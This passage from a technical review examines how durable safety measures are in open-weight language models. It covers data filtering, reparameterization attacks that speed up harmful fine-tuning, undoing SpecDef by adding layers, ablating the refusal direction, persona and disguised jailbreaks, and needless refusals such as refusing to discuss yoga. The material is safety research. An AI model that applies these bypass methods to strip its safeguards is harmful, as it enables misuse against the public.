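The limit can be low. Rosati and colleagues trained BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, to stop distinguishing two of four news topics. One such model needed 280 training steps to relearn the distinction, while a version with the same outputs needed 25. For this attack, a certificate based on the outputs could therefore guarantee at most 25 steps. The comparison comes from a single run, but one counterexample is enough to establish the limit.

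They were mainly interested in certificates based on mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Even if a model's weights reveal nothing about the data its developer removed, the model may need only one training step to learn it. For example, let $f(x) = ax$ be a model with one weight, $a$, and inputs of 1 and −1, and let the forbidden task be to return the input. At $a = 0$ the output is always 0, so it reveals nothing about the right answer. The loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$ and its gradient at 0 is −1, so a single step of size 1 moves $a$ to 1, where the model does the task perfectly.

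If the same silent model is written with two weights, $f(x) = abx$, how quickly gradient descent can change it depends on the starting weights. From $(a, b) = (0, 1)$, one step is again enough. At $(0, 0)$, both gradients are zero, so gradient descent never moves the weights, although anyone who can edit them can move them off zero by hand.

The ceiling doesn't apply to a certificate that takes the actual weights into account, but such a certificate protects only against people who start from those weights. A customer adapting a model to its own paperwork will normally start from them, but a determined attacker can rewrite the model first. The ceiling also doesn't always have to be low, because a model might be slow to recover in every equivalent version. Rosati and colleagues don't rule this out, but they show that removing information isn't enough to ensure it.

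### Filtering dangerous biology from the training data

The most important test case is a defense that looked unusually durable. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model never trained on text about dangerous biology is harder to misuse than one trained to refuse or forget. They trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), with and without filtering the data. The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8% of documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. A weaker version used a second program to restore harmless documents to the final stage. The released collection contains 18 models, according to *deep ignorance unfiltered*, EleutherAI's page for the unfiltered model.

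O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of fairly harmless biology related to biological weapons. Because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full test, compared with 25% for random guessing, they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone and also ran a version in which the model never sees the choices side by side. The filtered models knew much less about the subject, and the researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities.

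They then tried to teach the missing material back by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the filtered subjects. After about 10,000 training steps, the models still showed substantial resistance, while earlier defenses, which developers add after the main training, usually failed within a few hundred. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defense that scrambles a model's activations on harmful topics.

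O'Brien and colleagues cautioned that a filtered model could still answer a question when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. They also doubted that 10,000 steps is much of an obstacle, since anyone equipped to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. Getting good training data may be a bigger obstacle. WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to create, and O'Brien and colleagues suggested that an attacker's data could cost tens of thousands of dollars.

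### The 2026 retest

Rosati and colleagues made a second, equivalent version of the strongly filtered model and of the unfiltered one by rescaling matrices in the attention layers so that the changes cancel out. They trained all four models on 1,172 WMDP-Bio questions, in batches of four for 293 updates, and kept another 100 for testing. Each result is an average over three runs with the questions in different orders.

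| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Median updates to reach 60% in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rewritten | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rewritten | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

As released, the filtered model learned more slowly than the unfiltered one. Rewriting the filtered model made it learn the training questions as fast as the unfiltered model, and rewriting the unfiltered model made it the slowest of the four versions. Since the rewriting used no data or training, Rosati and colleagues call the original resistance an artifact of how the models were written, and suggest that filtering may add little or no resistance.

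That conclusion is stronger than this experiment supports. On the held-out questions, rewriting narrowed the filtered model's deficit from about 15 points to 6, though with 100 questions, an uncertainty of about 5 points in each score is normal. The comparison is also uneven. Under the ceiling argument, an attacker will use the fastest version of either model, so the fastest filtered version should be compared with the fastest unfiltered one. Rosati and colleagues tested the unfiltered model only as released and in a version that slowed it down. If a favorable rewriting would speed up the unfiltered model too, filtering may still provide an advantage.

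The two studies also used different training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained on scientific text and tested whether the models could use that knowledge to answer questions. The retest trained on the questions themselves, including ones that a model can guess from the choices, so some of the gain may come from getting better at multiple-choice tests. It was also far shorter, at 293 updates against about 10,000, and used plain gradient descent at one learning rate. Adam reduced the effect of lopsided weights in the two-weight example and might do so here. Rosati and colleagues do limit one statement of their conclusion to "these runs and budget".

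The measured resistance also depends heavily on how well the attacker tunes the training, which is a separate reason for doubt. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, an earlier paper by an overlapping group, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained the strongly filtered model with a variant of Adam and no rewriting. The model reached 60% on WMDP-Bio after about 126 steps at the highest learning rate they tried, but only 48% after 510 steps at the next rate down.

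O'Brien and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), published the same month as the retest, still called strict filtering one of the most promising safeguards for open-weight models and cited *Deep Ignorance* as support. Several *Deep Ignorance* authors work at the institute, which is a British government body. The retest gives good reason to stop treating the 10,000 steps as a property of the filtered model alone, but it does not show that filtering is useless.

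### Slowing an attacker by raising the curvature

Rewriting a model can slow an attack as well as speed it up, and *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control* develops this idea as a defense. Gradient descent overshoots when its steps are too large for the sharpest direction, so the largest curvature limits the step size in every direction. Suppose the loss has a curvature of 1 in the direction the attacker wants to go, and one step of size 1 would reach the goal. If the defender raises the curvature in some other direction to a million, the attacker needs a step size of about one millionth, and halving the distance to the goal takes roughly 700,000 steps.

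The method, SpecDef, greatly increases how far selected weight matrices stretch their inputs and adds layers that cancel the effect. On Llama-3.1-8B, multiplying the stretch by factors of up to a billion changed benchmark scores by at most about one point. With a factor of a million, retraining the model on hazardous biology or harmful answers failed at every learning rate tried. Optimizers designed to adjust to curvature also failed when the factor was large enough. Small factors can speed up the attack, because they enlarge the gradients without making training unstable.

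SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, so a developer who releases weights for others to adapt would lose much of the benefit of releasing them.

This defense offers much less protection against an informed attacker. Let $M$ be the largest factor by which any weight matrix in a protected network with $n$ layers can stretch a vector. Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker can find an equivalent network in which no matrix stretches a vector by more than $M^{1/k}$, by adding at most $(k-1)n$ layers. A factor of one million falls to 1,000 if the network doubles in depth and to 100 if it triples. The number of layers needed to bring the stretching below a given limit therefore grows only with the logarithm of $M$. They also argue that, under standard assumptions about the network, any method that slows training without limit by raising curvature must work through the weight matrices,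 so the same attack applies to all such methods.

In a test on SmolLM2, a language model with 360 million weights, every layer was protected. Undoing a factor of 100,000 required a model about 4 times as large, and undoing a factor of 10 million required one about 10 times as large. In the second case, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. The extra computation is minor for a model this small, but the same multiple could deter an attacker with little money from targeting a very large one.

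The theorem gives an amount of resources that is enough for the attack, but an attack that needs less may exist. Rosati and colleagues consider that unlikely for the general class of methods, but they concede that SpecDef doesn't try to hide its extra layers, so an adversary could reverse it more directly. They recommend this kind of defense against accidental loss of safeguards, not against determined attackers.

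### Units that survive rewriting

A developer who wants to state a radius has several units to choose from:

| Unit | Does the radius survive rewriting? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between weights | No | Equivalent models can have very different radii |
| Distance relative to layer size | Only when whole layers are rescaled | Rewriting within a layer can still change it |
| Divergence between outputs | Yes | It does not measure how hard a change is to make |
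| Training steps under one fixed attack | No | Another version or learning rate may be faster |
| Steps, compute or money under the best known attack | Yes, if the attacker may rewrite first | A better attack can lower it |

Peng and colleagues measure each change relative to the size of its layer, which corrects for the rescaling in the basic ReLU argument. If a layer becomes ten times as large, so does the permitted change. But suppose a layer has two hidden units with incoming weights of 1 and 1, and we rescale these to 1.4 and 0.2 and adjust the outgoing weights to keep the model's output the same. The layer's length is still $\sqrt{2}$. Before the rescaling, deleting the second unit by setting its incoming weight to zero took a change 71% as long as the layer. Afterward it takes a change only 14% as long. Language models can be rewritten in more ways than this, so normalized distance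 is suitable for comparing models that nobody has deliberately rewritten, but unsafe as a guarantee against an attacker.

Divergence between output distributions does not depend on how a model is written, because equivalent models give the same outputs. Dinh and colleagues make this point about the KL divergence and contrast it with flatness, which does depend on how the model is written. The quadratic approximation to the KL divergence, $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top F\delta$, also stays the same if we rewrite the starting model and the changed model in the same way, because the changes in $F$ and $\delta$ cancel, but the largest curvature in $F$ alone can change.

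This unit measures how much a model's behavior has changed, but it is a poor measure of how easily someone could change it. The two versions of BERT-Tiny had zero divergence from each other, even though one recovered in 280 steps and the other in 25. A guarantee stated in this unit can also be nearly circular, because measuring divergence on safety prompts already requires testing the new model. The unit is useful to a company that controls each update and can reject any that exceeds a limit.

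For open weights, the effort needed to cause harm is a better measure than distance between weights, provided that the attacker in the test tries hard. In another experiment, Rosati and colleagues trained a small part of a language model to sort news by topic. They shrank the signal entering that part, which left the model's initial outputs unchanged. At full strength, the model typically reached the target accuracy after one step. At one-fiftieth strength it took 306 steps, and at one-hundredth it failed to get there in 500. A suitably larger learning rate would restore the original training path exactly, so the apparent resistance came entirely from holding the learning rate fixed.

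Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, handle this better by counting the training tokens that a filtered model needs to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one, using whichever learning rate and schedule needs the fewest. For models with about a billion weights, the count was 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone and 2.09 million when they also trained the model against medical text throughout pretraining. They did not search over equivalent versions of each model, and doing so might lower both counts. The first count is thousands of times smaller than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the studies used different models, subjects and definitions of recovery. A radius in tokens therefore has to be reported with the training data and the point at which the attack counts as successful.

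Attacks that use different methods can be compared by their cost in dollars. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, filtered viral proteins from the training data of models that process protein sequences instead of text. Fine-tuning on the missing virus families restored the lost performance, and for the largest models, with 3 billion weights, this cost about $80 in computing time. The figure assumes that the attacker already has the sequences. It is also only an upper limit on the cost of the cheapest attack, since a later method, including one that starts by rewriting the model, could cost less.

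## Measurements of safety under random and worst-case weight changes

Researchers can also study safety by experiment, changing a model's weights and testing the result. They have moved weights in random directions, in the most damaging direction a search could find, and in directions taken from fine-tuning. How far the weights can move while the model stays safe differs so much between these directions that a distance means little unless the direction is also given.

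### The safety basin

The term "safety basin" comes from Peng and colleagues, who tested four chat models: Vicuna-7B-v1.5 (built on LLaMA2), LLaMA3-8B-instruct, Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2 and LLaMA2-7B-chat. For each model they drew a random direction, scaled it to the size of each layer's weights, and moved the weights along it in 20 steps, from −0.5 to 0.5 times that size. At each step they sent the model 80 harmful requests from AdvBench and counted a request as a successful attack if the answer contained no standard refusal phrase.

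Near the original model, the attack success rate hardly changed. Further out it rose almost vertically, so the plot looks like a basin with a flat floor and steep walls. All four models showed this shape along single random directions and on planes spanned by two random directions. The result surprised Peng and colleagues because training on a few harmful examples can undo a model's alignment, which had suggested that a small weight change in any direction might do the same.

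The safe region need not extend equally far on both sides of the original model. The paper gives sample answers from LLaMA2-7B-chat with its weights moved along one direction. With the weights moved a quarter of the layer size one way, the model wrote fluently, solved an arithmetic problem and complied with a request for a tutorial on computer viruses. With the weights moved the same distance the other way, it refused the harmful request but could no longer solve the arithmetic problem. At half the layer size, it produced nonsense on both sides.

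Some neighbors are safer than the original model. Peng and colleagues tried six jailbreak prompts that other researchers had optimized against LLaMA2-7B-chat, and four worked. Small random changes to the weights made some of these four fail, probably because the prompts relied on the exact weights. Peng and colleagues point out that an attacker could respond by optimizing a prompt against several perturbed copies at once.

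### The VISAGE score

To summarize the landscape in one number, Peng and colleagues introduced VISAGE (volumetric index for safety alignment guided by explanation). For one random direction it is

$$\text{VISAGE} = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\big[\,100 - \text{ASR}(\alpha)\,\big], \qquad \text{ASR}(\alpha) < 100$$

where $\text{ASR}(\alpha)$ is the attack success rate in percent after a change of relative size $\alpha$, drawn uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5. A higher score means a safer neighborhood, so VISAGE is an average-case score. They average it over three directions, having found that three gave nearly the same result as eight.

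The condition on the right excludes points where the attack success rate is 100%, so the formula, read literally, measures the depth of the basin and can miss its width entirely. Suppose one model is perfectly safe up to 0.2 and another up to 0.4, and both comply with every request beyond that. Averaged over the whole range, they would score 40 and 80, but under the formula both score 100. Peng and colleagues describe the score in one place as an average over all the models they sampled and in another as the average depth of the basin, and they leave a measure of width to future work.

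The published ranking puts LLaMA3 first, then LLaMA2, Mistral and Vicuna. This order depends on the system prompt, the instructions an operator places at the start of every conversation. LLaMA3 had no default system prompt, so Peng and colleagues gave it LLaMA2's, which tells the model at length to avoid harmful content.

| Model | Own default prompt | LLaMA2's prompt | No prompt | Role-play prompt |
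|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B-instruct | none | 90.4 | 81.1 | 78.4 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | 85.3 | 85.3 | 80.7 | 86.6 |
| Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2 | 82.0 | 73.7 | 64.9 | 75.5 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 77.4 | 81.6 | 73.6 | 81.6 |

A VISAGE score describes a model together with its system prompt. With no prompt, LLaMA3 and LLaMA2 practically tie, but LLaMA3 drops to third when the prompt tells the model to play a character who obeys every order. Vicuna scores higher than Mistral under every prompt setting except the default. An older Mistral model, version 0.1, fell from 74.1 to 20.8 when Peng and colleagues removed its prompt. Anyone who downloads a model can make such a change to the prompt without changing the weights.

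### How well VISAGE predicts damage from fine-tuning

Peng and colleagues present VISAGE as a way to measure the risk of fine-tuning a model beforehand. They checked this on two of the four models. After full fine-tuning on 10 harmful examples, the attack success rate on all 520 AdvBench prompts was 85.2% for LLaMA2 and 89.2% for Vicuna. After 100 examples, it was 95.4% and 96.7%, respectively. LLaMA2, which had the higher VISAGE score, was slightly safer both times.

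This is very weak support. With two models, a coin toss would pick the safer one half the time. The ordinary test also gave the same prediction, since LLaMA2 started at 0.2% and Vicuna at 2.5%. Comparing LLaMA2 with LLaMA3 would have been more informative, because the ordinary test and VISAGE ranked them in opposite orders, but Peng and colleagues did not fine-tune LLaMA3. The gaps after fine-tuning are also too small to matter in practice, since LLaMA2 and Vicuna both complied with most requests.

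Later measurements by Bach and colleagues are no better evidence that VISAGE predicts how well a model's safety survives fine-tuning. They used 100 random directions per model and had a second model, Llama Guard 3, judge the answers. Qwen2.5-7B scored 78.5 and LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 67.7, so Qwen should have stayed safer after fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned both on 3,000 harmless examples from Dolly, chosen in three different ways. Qwen ended with the higher attack success rate every time. With randomly chosen examples, the rates were 12.7% for Qwen and 9.8% for LLaMA. In a longer experiment with four tasks in a row, the order matched VISAGE's prediction (36.7% for Qwen and 44.2% for LLaMA), but the rates varied so much between stages that the difference is not convincing. Bach and colleagues also set the range of $\alpha$ separately for each model, which makes the scores hard to compare.

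The data are more useful for tracking one model over time. Fine-tuning on the random Dolly examples lowered Qwen's VISAGE score from 78.5 to 57.0 and LLaMA's from 67.7 to 52.8. Fine-tuning on the examples with the largest gradients lowered both scores to about 49, and the plot for Qwen shows a much narrower basin afterward. So fine-tuning on harmless data can leave a model less able to stay safe under further weight changes, even when its own attack success rate is still fairly low.

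### Random directions in other models

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) extended the measurements to other abilities in *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, an earlier title of the paper behind the certificate for Qwen2.5-7B. They added noise of the same size, not scaled to the layer, to every weight of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-weight Mistral model, then tested general knowledge, math, coding and safety.

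Each ability had its own basin inside a wider one for general knowledge. In Llama and Qwen, the safety basin was about as wide as the one for general knowledge, and coding failed first. In Mistral, the safety basin was much narrower, so random changes would make the model unsafe while it kept most of its general knowledge. Models that also process images had basins too, with narrower ones for safety than for reading text in pictures.

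Peng and colleagues found that ability, unlike safety, declines gradually. Chen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to scoring. A benchmark that marks each finished answer right or wrong gives a flat floor, while one based on the probabilities the model assigns to answers gives a smooth curve. They confirmed the smooth curve for Qwen2.5-7B. But Peng and colleagues describe their measure only as performance on three subjects from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. If it is right, scoring also accounts for part of the safety basin's flatness, because a model can become much more inclined to comply with harmful requests before any of its answers changes from refusal to compliance.

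Across the flat floor, the model's wording can change even though its safety stays about the same. Chen and colleagues asked nine copies of Qwen2.5-7B, with noise added to their weights, for a plan to hack a government database, and switched off all randomness in choosing words. All nine refused, but in different words, and one offered advice on cybersecurity instead.

Using 100,000 samples, Chen and colleagues also concluded with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's safety score exactly unchanged at $\sigma = 0.01$, and more than 65% do at $\sigma = 0.02$. These noise levels do not fit the rest of the paper, in which noise of 0.006 reduces the same model's coding score to zero and the tested range for this experiment ends at 0.003. The labels are probably ten times too large, as they are in another figure in the same appendix. If so, the 90% result applies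 at $\sigma = 0.001$, which is also the highest noise level at which the raw safety score stays at its maximum in the paper's table.

The test disqualifies a direction if even one verdict changes, so the directions that failed may have been only slightly worse. It does not measure how much worse they were.

Larger models have wider basins. Peng and colleagues found a wider basin in LLaMA2-13B-chat than in the 7B version. Chen and colleagues compared six Qwen2.5 models and found hardly any basin at 0.5 billion weights, a clear one at 7 billion, and one nearly twice as wide at 32 billion. They conclude that larger models better resist fine-tuning and jailbreaks, but they derive this from their smoothing bound and did not test it by attacking the larger models. The radius certified by this bound was already tiny, and it only doubles when a model tolerates twice as much noise.

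### The worst direction and the directions of training

For the worst case, Chen and colleagues used an optimizer to search for the direction that raised the loss most, and scaled it to the same length as the random directions. All three models lost every ability at the smallest step on the plot, so their curves coincide. The plot therefore shows a sharp drop in ability, but not how close to the original model the drop begins.

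They then took three directions from fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B and stretched each to the same length:

- The direction toward Qwen2.5-7B-1M, an official version for very long texts, gave a basin much like the random ones.
- Training for one epoch (one pass through the data) on Alpaca gave a direction with a narrower and steeper basin.
- In the direction of ten training steps on AdvBench, with compliant answers, the model quickly lost all its abilities and replied to questions only with an agreeable opening phrase.

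Because of the stretching, a point on the line at a noise level of 0.001 is a distance of about 87 from the original model, whereas a typical Alpaca run in the paper moved the weights by 3.14. The curve therefore describes models about 28 times further out than training went, on a straight line that real training need not have followed. It can be used to compare how dangerous the directions are, but not to measure the safety of the fine-tuned models.

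Chen and colleagues also argue that harmless fine-tuning should do less damage than random noise because it aims to improve the model, but their own data on a small model, GPT-2 with 127 million weights, suggest the opposite. They measured the model's loss, or how badly it predicted its original kind of training text, first under random noise and then during fine-tuning on web text. Fine-tuning raised the loss from 3.05 to 3.51 at a distance of $0.00005\sqrt{d}$ from the original weights, where $d$ is the number of weights. Random noise had to move the weights 300 to 400 times as far to do the same damage. If the units in the table are correct, a trained direction can do much more damage than a typical random one, and random noise badly underestimates the harm of fine-tuning at the same distance. These figures measure general ability, not safety.

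Random sampling describes typical directions well but reveals very little about rare ones. If three random directions are all safe, we can be 95% confident only that at most 63% of directions are unsafe. With 100 safe directions the limit falls to 3%, and with 100,000 to 0.003%, but even a share that small could include every direction an attacker would choose. The data determine the direction in which training moves the weights, so training can follow an unsafe direction even if random sampling would almost never find it.

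Peng and colleagues tried to plot a model's path during harmful fine-tuning, but the path was nearly perpendicular to any random direction. They therefore plotted the safety landscape along a direction that passes through the fine-tuned models. On that plot, five epochs of training on 100 harmful examples moved LLaMA2-7B-chat steadily out of the safe region.

A fine-tuned model can therefore be unsafe even inside the basin. Chen and colleagues observe that common fine-tuning runs move the weights by no more than 251, the length of the random noise the original model tolerates. One run they list, on AdvBench, moved the weights by only 0.071, but moving them in the direction of this kind of training destroyed the model's abilities.

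### A narrow basin

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, compared how a model's safety changes along two directions in weight space. They computed the alignment direction by subtracting the weights of an unaligned Llama-2-7B from those of the aligned version, and obtained a harmful direction by fine-tuning on harmful data. The model stayed safe over a wide range along the alignment direction, but its safety fell sharply after a small move in the harmful direction. They call this shape a narrow safety basin and used it to design a defense that penalizes movement away from the alignment direction.

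The measurement supports a narrower claim than the paper makes. The abstract states that changes perpendicular to the alignment direction rapidly compromise safety, but the landscape plots only one such direction, the harmful one. In a space with billions of dimensions, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to any given one. This includes the random directions Peng and colleagues tested, along which LLaMA2-7B-chat stayed safe for a considerable distance. Most changes perpendicular to the alignment direction must therefore be fairly harmless, and the direction of harmful fine-tuning is an exception.

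Yang and colleagues also compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The alignment direction had an average similarity of 0.0006 with the harmful directions and 0.0085 with random ones, and they take the lower figure as a sign that alignment has a special relation to harm. The random figure looks suspiciously high, because a formula that Peng and colleagues use gives about 0.00001 for two random directions in a model with 7 billion weights. Yang and colleagues may have compared smaller pieces of the model, where larger values are normal. Both figures are close to zero, so they are little help in identifying which directions are dangerous.

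Alignment also survives only a limited distance along the wide direction, because the unaligned model lies on the same line and moving far enough back toward it removes the alignment. Between the unaligned and aligned versions of LLaMA2-7B, Peng and colleagues found that safety stayed roughly constant only near the aligned model.

### Quantization and noise

*Aligned but Fragile* reports that simple changes can weaken safety without any training. The study tested three kinds of change on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Quantization rounded the weights to 4 bits, and in one case rounded the activations too. Weight noise added a random number to every weight. Activation noise added random numbers to the activations during the computation, in proportion to how much they normally vary. The prompts came from HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, and three graders judged the same answers: a classifier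 made for HarmBench, Llama Guard 3, and a search for refusal phrases. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Change | Perplexity | Attack success, HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard 3 | Refusal phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 4-bit weights | 9.0 | 21.0% | 18.3% | 22.8% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 13.9 | 25.7% | 37.0% | 41.3% |
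| Weight noise, level 1 | 10.4 | 14.7% | 11.0% | 16.3% |
| Weight noise, level 1.5 | 13.9 | 15.7% | 15.3% | 21.7% |
| Weight noise, level 2 | 20.8 | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% |
| Activation noise, 8% | 12.3 | 20.3% | 19.3% | 23.7% |
| Activation noise, 12% | 22.3 | 23.3% | 62.7% | 56.0% |

The results for weight noise mostly fit the safety basin, although they seem at first to contradict it. Level 1 noise made the model noticeably worse at predicting text but raised the attack success rate by only 3 or 4 points. On a plot that runs from 0% to 100%, with walls that rise most of the way, an increase that small would look like a flat floor. The study also started from a higher attack success rate than Peng and colleagues did, 10.7% on HarmBench compared with 0.38% for the same model on AdvBench. If HarmBench contains more requests that the model only just refuses, small weight changes would make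 it comply with more of them.

The noise levels can't be compared across studies. *Aligned but Fragile* does not state a unit for its noise levels. A standard deviation of 1 in every weight would be more than 100 times the noise that ruined Qwen2.5-7B's coding, so the true unit must be far smaller. Peng and colleagues measured changes relative to layer size, which is a third scale.

Quantization damaged safety more than its effect on general ability would suggest. Rounding only the weights raised perplexity by 9% but roughly doubled the attack success rate. Weight noise at level 1.5 raised perplexity by 68%, but all three graders rated the noisy model safer than the quantized one. Rounding the activations too gave the same perplexity as that noise, with far more harmful answers. The error from rounding weights depends on the weights themselves, so it isn't a typical random direction, and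 a basin measured with random noise may not predict its effect.

The effect varied by model. Qwen2-7B-Instruct gave harmful answers to about 30% of the requests before quantization. Rounding its weights to 4 bits lowered that rate slightly according to two graders and left it unchanged according to the third. An operator therefore has to test the quantized model and can't assume that quantization is safe or unsafe in general.

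### Scoring a ruined model

When *Aligned but Fragile* rounded both the weights and the activations of Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the model's perplexity rose from 7.6 to 3,232, which means it produced gibberish. The measured attack success rate was 0% with the HarmBench classifier, 72% with Llama Guard 3 and 100% with a search for refusal phrases. The search counts any answer without a refusal phrase as compliance, even gibberish, while the classifier apparently requires an answer that would help the attacker.

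The graders' results also differed for less damaged models. At the strongest activation noise on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the rate was 62.7% with Llama Guard 3 and 23.3% with the HarmBench classifier, although the two gave similar figures for the undamaged model. The more a change degrades a model, the more its safety score depends on the choice of grader.

The walls in the plots of Peng and colleagues come partly from this effect, since they searched for refusal phrases. They repeated the experiment with Llama Guard 2 as the judge and with a second set of harmful requests, and the basin appeared each time. But Llama Guard 3, a later version, gave a high attack success rate to gibberish, so agreement between phrase search and Llama Guard 2 doesn't prove that the models were complying with harmful requests. LLaMA2-7B-chat provides better evidence. It stayed fluent until the change exceeded about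 0.4 of the layer size, but its attack success rate was already high at smaller changes, so some models outside the safe region write well and comply with harmful requests.

The worst direction that Chen and colleagues found is harder to interpret because it destroyed every ability together, which left a broken model rather than a capable and harmful one. The AdvBench direction also produced a broken model, which agreed to requests but gave no real answers. Hossain and colleagues require a changed model to keep at least 90% of its exam score, so neither direction would count under their rule. A search relevant to misuse would look for the change that makes a model most harmful while preserving its other abilities, and Chen and colleagues did not run one.

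One of their experiments comes closer, using two directions from the gradients of fine-tuning on computer code, one from code with hidden security flaws and the other from sound code. General knowledge held up over an equally wide range in both directions. Safety failed much sooner in the flawed-code direction, so part of that line contains models that are unsafe but still knowledgeable. Random directions in the same model did not reveal this, because along them the safety basin was about as wide as the basin for general knowledge.

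## Measurements of safety under changes to internal activations

A weight change affects a model's answers only by altering its activations, but activations can also change while the weights stay fixed. An operator may round the activations to save memory or add a vector to them to steer the model, and an unusual prompt may produce activations unlike any that occurred in safety training. A model therefore also has a neighborhood of possible activations, which tests of changed weights may not cover.

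### How a weight change shifts an activation

Suppose a layer multiplies an activation $h$ by a matrix $W$. Changing the matrix by $D$ shifts the result by $Dh$, and the length of this shift has a limit:

$$\|Dh\| \le \|D\|\,\|h\|$$

Here $\|D\|$ is the largest factor by which $D$ stretches any vector. Later layers may enlarge the shift or shrink it.

How far an activation actually moves depends on its direction. Let $W$ be the identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, and let

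$$D = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

This $D$ has size 0.1, so it can shift an activation of length 5 by at most 0.5. It shifts $(0, 5)$ by the full 0.5, $(3, 4)$ by 0.4 and $(5, 0)$ not at all. The same weight change can therefore have a large effect on some prompts and none on others. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) found such a pattern in real models, where the weight changes from safety training shifted activations much more for unsafe inputs than for safe ones.

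We can reproduce any shift to a single activation by changing the matrix. A matrix with 0.06 and 0.08 in its top row and zeros below also has a size of 0.1, and adding it to $W$ shifts the output for $(3, 4)$ by $(0.5, 0)$. But it also shifts the output for $(6, 8)$ by $(1, 0)$, because doubling a matrix's input doubles its output. Someone who alters activations directly can choose a separate shift for each prompt and word, so some activation changes have no equivalent change to that matrix.

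In the model's first layer, a change to the input can also have the same effect as a weight change. In the example, changing the input from $(3, 4)$ to $(3.4, 4)$ is equivalent to changing $W$ by $D$, though perhaps no text produces that input.

### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they found a direction by subtracting the average activations on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. Removing this direction from the activations made the models refuse far fewer of 100 harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless requests too. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

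Arditi and colleagues also showed that removing the direction from the model's activations has exactly the same effect as one fixed change to the weights.

The title "Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" overstates the result for some models. On 159 requests from HarmBench, Llama-2-70B with the refusal direction removed had an attack success rate of 62.9% without a system prompt but only 4.4% with its default one. For Qwen-72B the rate was about 78% either way. The Llama model could still refuse without that direction when the system prompt asked for caution.

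Later studies have found that refusal involves several features, but *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing one direction was still enough to disable refusal in four models. Extra features can serve as a backup only if they work independently of the main one. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) traces the refusal direction to the parts of the model that produce it. Each layer has two such parts and the embedding layer is one more, so 25 contribute to a direction measured after 12 layers. Steering the outputs of a subset reproduced the effect of steering the direction itself.

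### Recognizing harm without refusing

A model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. *HARC* (Chua, Wu et al., 2026) builds on an earlier finding that harm recognition and refusal have separate directions in a model's activations. The harm direction appears at the last token of the request, and the refusal direction appears at the formatting tokens just before the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions were most similar around layer 12 and diverged in the late layers. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) also found that the refusal direction was nearly perpendicular to directions for harmful intent in four models.

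Chua and colleagues measured both signals in Llama-3.1-8B under three kinds of jailbreak prompt:

- Prompts that gave the model a persona left the harm signal in place but suppressed the refusal signal.
- Reworded requests suppressed the harm signal, while the refusal signal stayed active.
- Requests disguised as computer code suppressed both.

The reworded requests count against the idea that the refusal direction works as a switch, because the model complied even though the signal was on. Both signals were strong while the model was writing its harmful answers to the persona prompts and reworded requests, apparently too late to stop them, and were weaker for the code prompts.

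HARC (harmfulness-and-refusal coupling) is a fine-tuning method that tries to make the two signals appear together. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the cosine similarities between the model's activations and the two directions. On a harmful prompt, the method adds this penalty to the loss:

$$\max(0,\ 0.5 - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\ 0.5 - p_{\text{ref}})$$

The penalty disappears once both similarities reach 0.5. On harmless prompts, a similar penalty pushes both toward zero or below. The method applies these penalties while the model reads the prompt and while it answers. Neither penalty compares one signal with the other, so the coupling is indirect, but after training the two directions were much more alike in the layers that HARC had targeted.

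Chua and colleagues tested HARC on models with up to 72 billion weights. In the table, harmfulness is a judge's average rating of the answers to four kinds of jailbreak prompt, rescaled from 0 to 1. Needless refusals are the share of harmless requests from the CoCoNot test that the model refused.

| Model | Harmfulness, before | After HARC | Needless refusals, before | After HARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
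| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.430 | 0.092 | 7.4% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.632 | 0.133 | 9.4% | 4.2% |
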